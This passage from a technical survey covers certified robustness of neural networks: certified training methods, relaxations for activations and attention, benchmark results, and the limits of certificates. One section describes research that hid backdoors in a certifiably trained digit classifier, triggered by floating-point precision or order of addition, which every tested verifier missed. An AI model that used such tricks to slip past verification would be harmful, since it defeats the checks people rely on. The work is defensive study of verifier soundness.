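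The penalty for wrong answers is also limited, since a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect answers, all on two benchmarks. It scored zero on both but still finished fourth. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

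## Training networks whose bounds are tight

The tightness of a relaxation depends heavily on the network's weights, so training can improve it. Certified training includes a bound on the worst-case loss in the training objective, so that the finished network is both robust and easy to certify.

### Training on the upper bound

Wong and Kolter train the network to lower an upper bound on the worst-case loss at each training image, rather than the ordinary loss. The bound is log(1 + Σ e^(−b_i)), where b_i is the relaxed lower bound on the margin over rival class i. Their dual network computes each b_i with ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so standard training software can compute the bound's gradient with respect to the weights and adjust them to lower the bound.

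Suppose training could change one weight in the running example, the factor w that multiplies the ReLU in the rival's logit:

m(x) = 1.2 − x2 − w·ReLU(x1 − x2).

The original network has w = 1. On the unit square, the prediction is robust for any w from 0 up to 1.2. The triangle bound is 0.2 − 0.5w, so it certifies the network only if w is below 0.4. The interval bound is 0.2 − w, so w must be below 0.2. Reducing w from 1 to 0.3 makes the triangle bound positive, which certifies the network, but doesn't make it more robust on this square because the true minimum margin stays at 0.2.

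The change can reduce accuracy on other inputs. Suppose the input (3, 0.5) belongs to the rival class. The first class's logit there is 0.7 and the rival's is 2.5w. With w = 0.3, the rival's logit is 0.75, so the network classifies the input correctly. With w below 0.2, the rival's logit is below 0.5 and the network misclassifies the input.

In Wong and Kolter's 2018 test on MNIST at ε = 0.1, training on the bound cut the proved upper limit on the adversarial error rate from 100% to 5.82%, while the error on unperturbed images rose only from 1.07% to 1.80%. A semidefinite method published at about the same time, limited to networks with one hidden layer, guaranteed an adversarial error of at most 35%.

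The bound is also useful after training, when the correct label is unknown. If it proves that the predicted class cannot change within ε, the input cannot be an altered version of an image within ε that the network classifies differently. Wong and Kolter point out that flagging every input without such a proof catches all adversarial examples with perturbations up to ε, but also raises some false alarms.

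### Looser bounds gave better networks

In practice, intervals have usually made better training losses than tighter relaxations, although the example suggests the opposite, since the tighter relaxation there lets w stay larger. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations, and certified each network at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it.

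Five relaxations were ranked by tightness by plotting the share of images that each one certified as ε grew, using a network with ordinary training. A larger area under the curve means a tighter relaxation. One of the five, hBox, uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact linear formulas everywhere else.

| Relaxation used in training | Area under the curve | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
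| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin (also Wong and Kolter's) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The order is almost exactly reversed. Intervals ranked first in five of six combinations of dataset and network, and were 0.7 percentage points behind CROWN-IBP in the sixth.

The relaxations themselves cannot be to blame, at least for hBox. It is always at least as tight as intervals, so it certifies every image that intervals certify on the same network. With the best possible weights for each, hBox could not do worse. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds worse weights when the relaxation is tighter. (The argument is not quite airtight, since training minimises a loss on training images and not the share of test images certified.)

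### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of a relaxation that make its loss hard to minimise. One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump.

CROWN's bounds jump because its lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1 when u exceeds −l. For example, the true minimum of ReLU(x + w) for x between −1 and 1, where training can adjust w, is 0 for every w up to 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 0 while w is at or just below 0, but it drops to w − 1, which is almost −1, as soon as w rises above 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop.

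hBox's bounds jump when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose the pre-activation of both neurons in the earlier network, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is changed from x to x + w. As w approaches 1, hBox's lower bound on the output falls towards −2. At w = 1 both neurons are always on, and the bound jumps to the exact answer, 0.

Intervals and Fast-Lin have no such jumps. Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), tends to 1 as l → 0 and to 0 as u → 0, so its lines change continuously into those of the stable cases.

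Fast-Lin's weakness is the second property, sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the interval bound is piecewise linear. A Fast-Lin or CROWN bound is a ratio of polynomials, because every slope is a ratio of bounds that depend on the weights, and each layer combines many such ratios. For a network with four hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the formula from Jovanović and colleagues allows a degree of up to 5.4 billion. Actual bounds may be much simpler, but functions of this kind can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

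Intervals are the only one of the five relaxations with neither problem, which fits the results. But five relaxations are a small sample, and they differ in other ways too. A more direct test used deliberately loosened intervals. One version widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU. Another widened it by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumped as the bounds changed, which made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. With infrequent jumps, the second version certified 81.8% of the images, against 80.0% for the first. With jumps a thousand times as frequent, it certified only 57.0%. When the widening was at most 0.01, frequent jumps did no harm.

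Jumps can spoil training when they are both large and frequent. There was no comparable test of sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but none of the repaired versions outperformed interval bounds. For instance, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the switch between slopes but creates new jumps where a neuron turns off.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tighter relaxations outperform looser ones. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to the weights. Averaging turns abrupt jumps in the loss into gradual changes and makes local minima shallower, but too much smoothing can move the lowest point away from that of the original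 loss.

The average has no convenient formula, so they estimated its gradient by sampling. For each random change to the weights, the method computes the loss with the change added and with it subtracted, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the difference. The next table shows the percentage of test images certified for a small convolutional network. The same complete verifier checked every network, so a tighter relaxation gave no advantage at certification.

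| Test | Intervals, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With smoothing, CROWN beat intervals in all four tests, which supports the explanation. The support is weaker at the larger radii, where CROWN led by less than half a point and ordinary interval training still beat both smoothed methods. The smoothed runs also started from networks trained on attacks, so the difference between the two CROWN columns is not due to smoothing alone.

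Sampling the loss in this way is too slow for larger networks. A faster version averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights, which only doubles the computation. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, at ε = 2/255, it let CROWN training reach a certified accuracy of 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for the best interval-based alternative tested on that network. The theory covers this version less well, since a gradient computed beside a jump contains no information about the jump. Balauca and colleagues say that discontinuity and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox.

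CROWN training still takes too much computation for the seven-layer network that most studies use, which has about 17 million parameters. Interval-based training gives looser bounds, but on that network it certifies more than 63% of test inputs at the same radius, which is currently more than smaller networks trained with tight bounds achieve.

### What interval training does to the weights

The interval bounds of a newly initialised deep network are far too wide to train on directly. Gowal and colleagues therefore started with the ordinary loss and a perturbation radius of zero, then gradually raised the radius while shifting towards the interval loss.

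The tightness ratio is the exact radius divided by the interval radius. In the running example, with the factor w between 0 and 1 and the neuron on, raising x2 lowers the margin directly but also raises it through the ReLU. The two effects partly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes. For a small perturbation ε, the exact radius is ε and the interval radius is (1 + 2w)ε, so reducing w from 1 to 0.2 raises the tightness ratio from 0.33 to 0.71.

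Interval training thus penalises paths that cancel, even where the cancellation makes the network more robust or more accurate. Mao and colleagues compared it with four other methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT runs attacks inside relaxed sets of hidden values and uses no intervals. IBP-R trains on attacks and uses intervals only to penalise the size of the relaxations. SABR, described below, computes intervals on a small part of the perturbation set. The accuracy columns are percentages.

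| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Intervals | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

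At a perturbation radius of 2/255, interval training gave by far the tightest intervals but the worst network, with ordinary accuracy 15.2 points below IBP-R's and certified accuracy 10.7 points below. Mao and colleagues took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers, so differences of a point or two may come from tuning, but these gaps are much larger. Although IBP-R's intervals were about 30 times too wide, a complete verifier could still certify most of the images its network classified correctly.

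At 8/255, interval training achieved certified accuracy 3.1 points higher than IBP-R, although its ordinary accuracy was 9.2 points lower. Larger perturbations make more neurons unstable, so a verifier can prove less about a network with loose bounds. Mao and colleagues found the same reversal on a smaller network, where interval training gave lower certified accuracy than training on attacks for ε up to 0.005 and higher certified accuracy for ε of 0.01 or more.

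### Training losses that are not bounds

These results suggest using interval bounds in the training loss without requiring that loss to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The most successful recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks, and the resulting loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss.

SABR runs an attack, then computes intervals on a small box that lies inside the full perturbation set and surrounds the point the attack finds. In the running example, if the attack stops at (0.5, 0.9) and the small box has radius 0.1, the neuron is off everywhere in the box. The interval bound on the margin is then 0.2, which happens to equal the true minimum for the whole square, whereas intervals on the whole square gave −0.8. But if the attack stopped at (0.5, 0.5), the small box would give 0.4, which is too high to be a valid lower bound for the whole square.

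MTL-IBP computes both an attack loss and an interval loss on the full set, and mixes them:

loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss.

With the attack at (0.5, 0.9), the attack loss is 0.554 and the interval loss is 1.171. For α = 0.05, the mixture is 0.585, slightly below the true worst-case loss of 0.598.

TAPS passes intervals through the first layers of the network to get a box of hidden values, then runs an attack inside that box on the remaining layers. The box is larger than the set of values the first layers can actually reach, and the attack may miss the worst point in the box, so the two errors partly offset each other.

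*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes SABR and MTL-IBP as expressive losses, meaning that each has a setting that moves it continuously from the attack loss to the full interval loss. The setting is the size of the small box for SABR and α for MTL-IBP. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Mao and colleagues found that shrinking SABR's box improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until its radius was about 40% of the full radius.

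The certificates are valid even though the training losses can underestimate the worst case, because a sound verifier checks the finished network on the full perturbation set and does not use the training loss. However, training with such a loss may produce a network about which the verifier can prove little.

These methods rely on branch-and-bound after training. In results that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) collected in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, incomplete verification certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 for a network trained with MTL-IBP, and complete verification raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, the increase was only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

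### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

Networks trained only on attacks are more accurate, so two methods from 2026 use them as teachers. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a network on a mixture of attack and interval margins, and pulls the values in its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average ordinary accuracy over six runs from 79.83% to 81.59%, and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The verifier could certify the teacher on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

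*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a term that compares the student's class probabilities on the attacked image with the teacher's on the original image. If the teacher gives 90% to the true class and 5% to a rival, the student's ideal margin between the two classes is log 18, or about 2.9. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

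AD-CERT reportedly certified 5.4 points more than CC-Dist when both used the same teacher and settings. That comparison probably favors AD-CERT, because the settings were chosen for it. CC-Dist's own published result is only about half a point below AD-CERT's.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The next table gives the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that retuned the main methods, followed by leading results from 2026. All of these results use the seven-layer network and ℓ∞ perturbations. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, compared with ten for CIFAR-10.

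| Test | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP (2025) | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| | SABR, retuned (2026) | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| | AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP (2025) | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| | AD-CERT (2026) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP (2025) | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| | AD-CERT (2026) | 40.06% | 28.19% |
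| | MTL-IBP, retuned (2026) | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Kaulen and colleagues obtained the retuned results by searching automatically over learning rates, schedules, attack settings and the balance between the two losses. On TinyImageNet, retuning a known method improved results more than inventing a new one. Retuning also improved older methods. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94% and its ordinary accuracy from 67.60% to 76.33%.

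Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. With good tuning, plain interval training certified 35.35% of the images, about the same as MTL-IBP's 35.27%, but its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 50.98% compared with 54.18%. SortNet, a different kind of network whose design prevents its outputs from changing faster than its inputs, did better at this radius, with a certified accuracy of 40.39% and an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%.

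Many of the small differences in the table may not be real. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, the results had standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. They also chose the settings that performed best on the test images, which they describe as a common practice in the field. When they used separate CIFAR-10 images to choose settings, the results were almost always worse, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

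Loose bounds now account for few of the images on which these networks can't be certified. At 2/255, AutoAttack found no error on 68.39% of the images for the AD-CERT network, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points to its certified accuracy, and at 8/255 less than one point. The network's accuracy on unperturbed images is about 9 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and about 20 points below at 8/255.

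## What the certificates cover: architectures, perturbations and rounding error

Most of the networks discussed so far are ReLU classifiers, with certificates that cover small changes to pixel values. Other architectures need other relaxations, which are usually looser. Even a tight certificate applies only to a particular input, perturbation set and property, and usually to a network that computes with exact real numbers.

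### Curved activations

A stable ReLU adds no relaxation error because its graph is a straight line over the neuron's input range. The graphs of sigmoid and tanh have no straight pieces, so every sigmoid or tanh neuron adds some.

Both functions are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. Where the function is concave, the chord between the interval's endpoints lies below the graph and every tangent lies above it. Where it is convex, the chord lies above the graph and the tangents lie below. If the interval contains zero, the best upper line often meets the graph at l and is tangent to it at a point to the right of zero. If that point would lie beyond u, the chord is the upper line.

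On the interval from 0 to 2, the chord of tanh has slope 0.482 and lies at most 0.28 below the graph. Splitting the interval at 1 and using a chord on each half reduces the largest error to about 0.08.

Newer activations such as GELU and Swish, which many language models use, have more complicated shapes. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, handle them all in the same way. They pick any slope m and shift the line up just far enough to clear the graph of the activation f:

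b(m) = max of f(x) − mx over l ≤ x ≤ u.

The line mx + b(m) is then a valid upper bound, and replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a lower bound. For tanh between 0 and 2 with m = 0.482, b is 0.28. The maximum of f(x) − mx is at an endpoint or where the slope of f equals m. For tanh and sigmoid, a formula gives those points. For GELU and Swish, the method first encloses the graph between two piecewise linear curves, using a limit on how steep the function can be. It does this once, before tuning the slopes by gradient descent as α-CROWN does.

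The table shows how many of 100 images each method certified on small convolutional networks, with ε = 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. Mish and LiSHT are two other smooth activations.

| Activation | MNIST: PGD found no error | α-CROWN | Shifted lines | CIFAR-10: PGD found no error | α-CROWN | Shifted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 61 | 5 | 23 |
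| Mish | 92 | 6 | 66 | 60 | 1 | 20 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 86 | 56 | 0 | 0 |

α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation for GELU. It breaks Mish into simpler functions and relaxes each one, so the errors accumulate. On networks with sigmoid and tanh, the two methods certified almost the same number of images.

### Max-pooling and attention

A verifier can rewrite max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each window of an image, as a chain of ReLUs like the one in the running example, but relaxing each ReLU adds error. For values between 0 and 1, the true maximum is at most 1, while the chords give an upper bound of 1.5 for two values and 1.875 for four.

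*CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined this rewriting with Wong and Kolter's dual network. In one test it certified 98% of the images, compared with 76% for PRIMA and 73% for DeepPoly. The older tools were also slow. PRIMA took 6.5 days to process 100 images on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

Transformers are harder to certify because of their attention layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average information from the tokens.

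A product qk is not convex, so a verifier encloses it between planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two planes bound it from below:

qk ≥ −q − k − 1 and qk ≥ q + k − 1.

At q = k = 0, both planes give −1, while the true product is 0. In general, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, and a score is the sum of many such products. The planes also leave out any connection between q and k. If q and k both equal an input x, their product x² cannot be negative, but the planes still allow −1.

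Linear bound propagation can use only one lower plane at a time, and an earlier transformer verifier always chose the same one of two candidates. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write the maximum of the two planes as the first plane plus the ReLU of the second minus the first. Relaxing that ReLU with a lower line of slope α gives a mixture of the planes, and the verifier can tune α as usual. This certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier's on six-layer transformers, but made little difference on one-layer transformers.

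Softmax adds error when a verifier bounds each weight separately, ignoring the constraint that the weights sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with three weights, in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The lower limits already sum to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the separate ranges would also allow the first two weights to be equal.

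*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of any weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has its own interval. The sum is monotonic in each score, so the minimum occurs with every score at an end of its interval. With K scores, there are 2^K such combinations. The minimum is reached by putting the scores with the smallest coefficients at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, so after sorting the scores by coefficient, only K + 1 combinations need checking.

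On small attention models that distinguish the digits 0 and 1, this raised the share of images certified at ε = 0.03 from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. No method can improve on this softmax bound using the score intervals alone. The remaining looseness comes from treating the scores as independent of one another and of the values they weight.

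### The largest networks verified

The largest networks in these studies are far smaller than current language models. The table compares them with Kimi K2, a 2025 language model from Moonshot that uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Network | Parameters | Property studied |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in the 2026 competition | Up to 76,000 | Image label |
| TinyBERT | 14.5 million | Sentiment of a text when one word's representation changes |
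| VGG-16 | 138 million | Image label, mostly with few pixels changed |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Behaviour under small changes to token representations |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | None |

Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 2,800 times as many as GPT-2 medium.

For GPT-2's first layer, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* derives its bounds on attention entirely by formula. For deeper layers, it replaces the network with a linear approximation, estimates the remaining error from samples, and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. The paper calls the results sound, and attacks on 450 combinations of input and radius found no counterexample. But samples can miss the largest error, so the results for deeper layers are not proofs in the sense used for VGG-16. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of queries, while attacks and random sampling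 found no failure on 90.9%. Certification took about 45 minutes per sample.

Some studies also simplify the transformer. Liu and colleagues omit the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which would also need relaxing.

### One input, one perturbation set, one property

A robustness certificate guarantees that a particular network assigns the same label to every input in a particular perturbation set. A certified accuracy of 65% means that the verifier succeeded on 65% of the test images, and a new image needs its own certificate. If the new image's correct label is unknown, the certificate can only show that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

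*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* studies global robustness, a broader property that requires the outputs for any two inputs in a large region to differ by at most δ whenever the inputs differ by at most ε. This matters for a controller that should react similarly in similar situations, but the property is harder to prove because both inputs can vary.

The perturbation set also has to include the input changes that matter. Language verifiers often let each coordinate of a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) vary by up to a radius ε. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates that its radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certificate at those radii doesn't cover changing even one word.

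### Rotations, paraphrases and synonyms

Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixels by a large amount, so a pixel box that contains all the rotated images is usually too big to certify. But the rotation depends on a single number, the angle, so a verifier can split the range of angles and enclose the images from each part in a smaller box.

In the running example, rotating the input (1, 0) about the origin by 0 to 90 degrees moves it along a quarter circle to (0, 1). The smallest box around that arc is the unit square, where the triangle bound is −0.3. Splitting the range of angles at 45 degrees gives two boxes, one with x1 ≥ x2 throughout and the other with x1 ≤ x2 throughout. The ReLU is stable in both, and the bound rises to the exact minimum of 0.2.

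To cover changes in meaning, a verifier can build the perturbation set from examples. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses sets spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. In a small sentiment classifier, two attention heads (parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) looked equally robust in an ordinary ε-ball. Across three sets of paraphrases, the first head's main target was certifiably stable in 43% to 57% of cases, while the second's ranged from 0% to 57%. A verifier can also vary the inputs of an image generator, but the certificate then covers only images that the generator can produce.

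For word substitutions, Xie and Alanwar draw a box around the embeddings of a word and up to eight synonyms. One box per word covers every combination of substitutions, which is about 10^19 texts for 20 words with nine choices each. The boxes also contain many points that don't correspond to any word, which loosens the bound.

The certificates also cover some recurrent networks for contexts of any length. Suppose a stored value h becomes 0.9h + u at each step, where u is between −0.1 and 0.1. If h starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range, because the largest possible next value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 and the smallest is −1. A verifier can therefore use this interval after any number of steps. The certificates hold for any number of repetitions of a block of text, even if an adversary perturbs each copy differently. Keeping them useful required special training, which left one type of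 network, Mamba, below 78% accuracy in two of three runs.

### Properties other than a fixed label

Some mistakes matter more than others, so *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) assigns a distance to each pair of labels. It requires the expected distance from the true label, calculated with the classifier's own probabilities, to stay below a limit.

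Suppose an image shows a hamster, with "mouse" at distance 1 and "truck" at distance 5. The verifier bounds the logits between 2 and 3 for hamster, 1.5 and 2.5 for mouse, and −2 and −1 for truck. These intervals do not certify the label, because the mouse logit could exceed the hamster logit. But the expected distance is a weighted sum of softmax outputs, so the sorting method above gives its exact maximum over these intervals. The maximum is about 0.70, with mouse and truck at their upper limits and hamster at its lower limit, so the expected distance stays below 1 even if the label changes.

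Qin and colleagues also verify that a network simulating a damped pendulum never predicts an increase in energy, and that a system reading handwritten digits makes only small errors in their sum. Before 2026, the standard file format for verification problems could not express many such properties. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0, released that year, supports nonlinear properties and properties that involve several networks.

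### Certified in theory, wrong on hardware

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The 32-bit format cannot represent 2^24 + 1, so the value is rounded to 2^24. Computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right therefore gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both.

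Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide backdoors in a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be certifiable. An added neuron detects the precision or the order of addition and changes the network's predictions in the targeted setting. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% on the same GPU when the batch size changed from ten images to one, because the software added the numbers in a different order.

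All ten tested configurations of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly, missed the precision backdoor on at least some images. They also all missed a backdoor that only a few orders of addition can trigger, although none of the eight environments tested used such an order.

These backdoors were deliberate, so they do not show that rounding often invalidates certificates for ordinary networks. In such networks, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when a margin is close to zero. But they can also break assumptions that a verifier relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that evaluates it only at the ends of an interval may therefore compute the wrong range.

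The verification competition has also had to deal with rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if, when run on a fixed version of the software, it met every condition with no tolerance.

### Directed rounding and proof checking

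With directed rounding, a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact network's output. Szász and colleagues prove that it also contains the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the deployment's precision and order of operations, and that order never changes. Otherwise the interval may not contain the deployed output. Keeping the guarantee therefore limits changes to hardware, batch size or software after verification. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

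Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their reported certificates with outward rounding, but state that the guarantees apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses deployed networks for certificates based on Lipschitz constants. Another option is to verify the program code, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error, may be easier to verify.

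Proof checking protects against errors in the verifier. A small independent program recomputes each bound from the verifier's dual multipliers, using exact fractions. A search over a million cases needs a million sets of multipliers, so proofs can become large and slow to check. Even an exact proof covers only the network as evaluated in exact arithmetic, so it would not detect the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built.

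### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids relaxations altogether. It adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove that if the classifier chooses this class with probability p > 0.5, the smoothed prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

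σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

In the running example, the original classifier is correct whenever both inputs are below 1.2. With σ = 0.5 and noise centred on (0.5, 0.5), this happens with probability p = 0.845, which gives a certified radius of 0.51. For a network too complicated to analyse, p has to be estimated from samples. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, the certified radius would typically be about 0.50.

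Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it works with any architecture. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a 552-million-parameter denoising network with a 305-million-parameter classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. For an image with 150,528 values, the largest ℓ∞ box inside a ball of that radius has a radius of only about 0.33/255.

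The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and has a small chance of being wrong. Each prediction also requires many runs of the network, whereas a network certified by relaxation needs only one.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks a different probabilistic guarantee, a bound on how often a language model produces rare unsafe outputs. Such a bound can be useful when outputs are random, but unlike a worst-case certificate, it would not rule out a harmful output.
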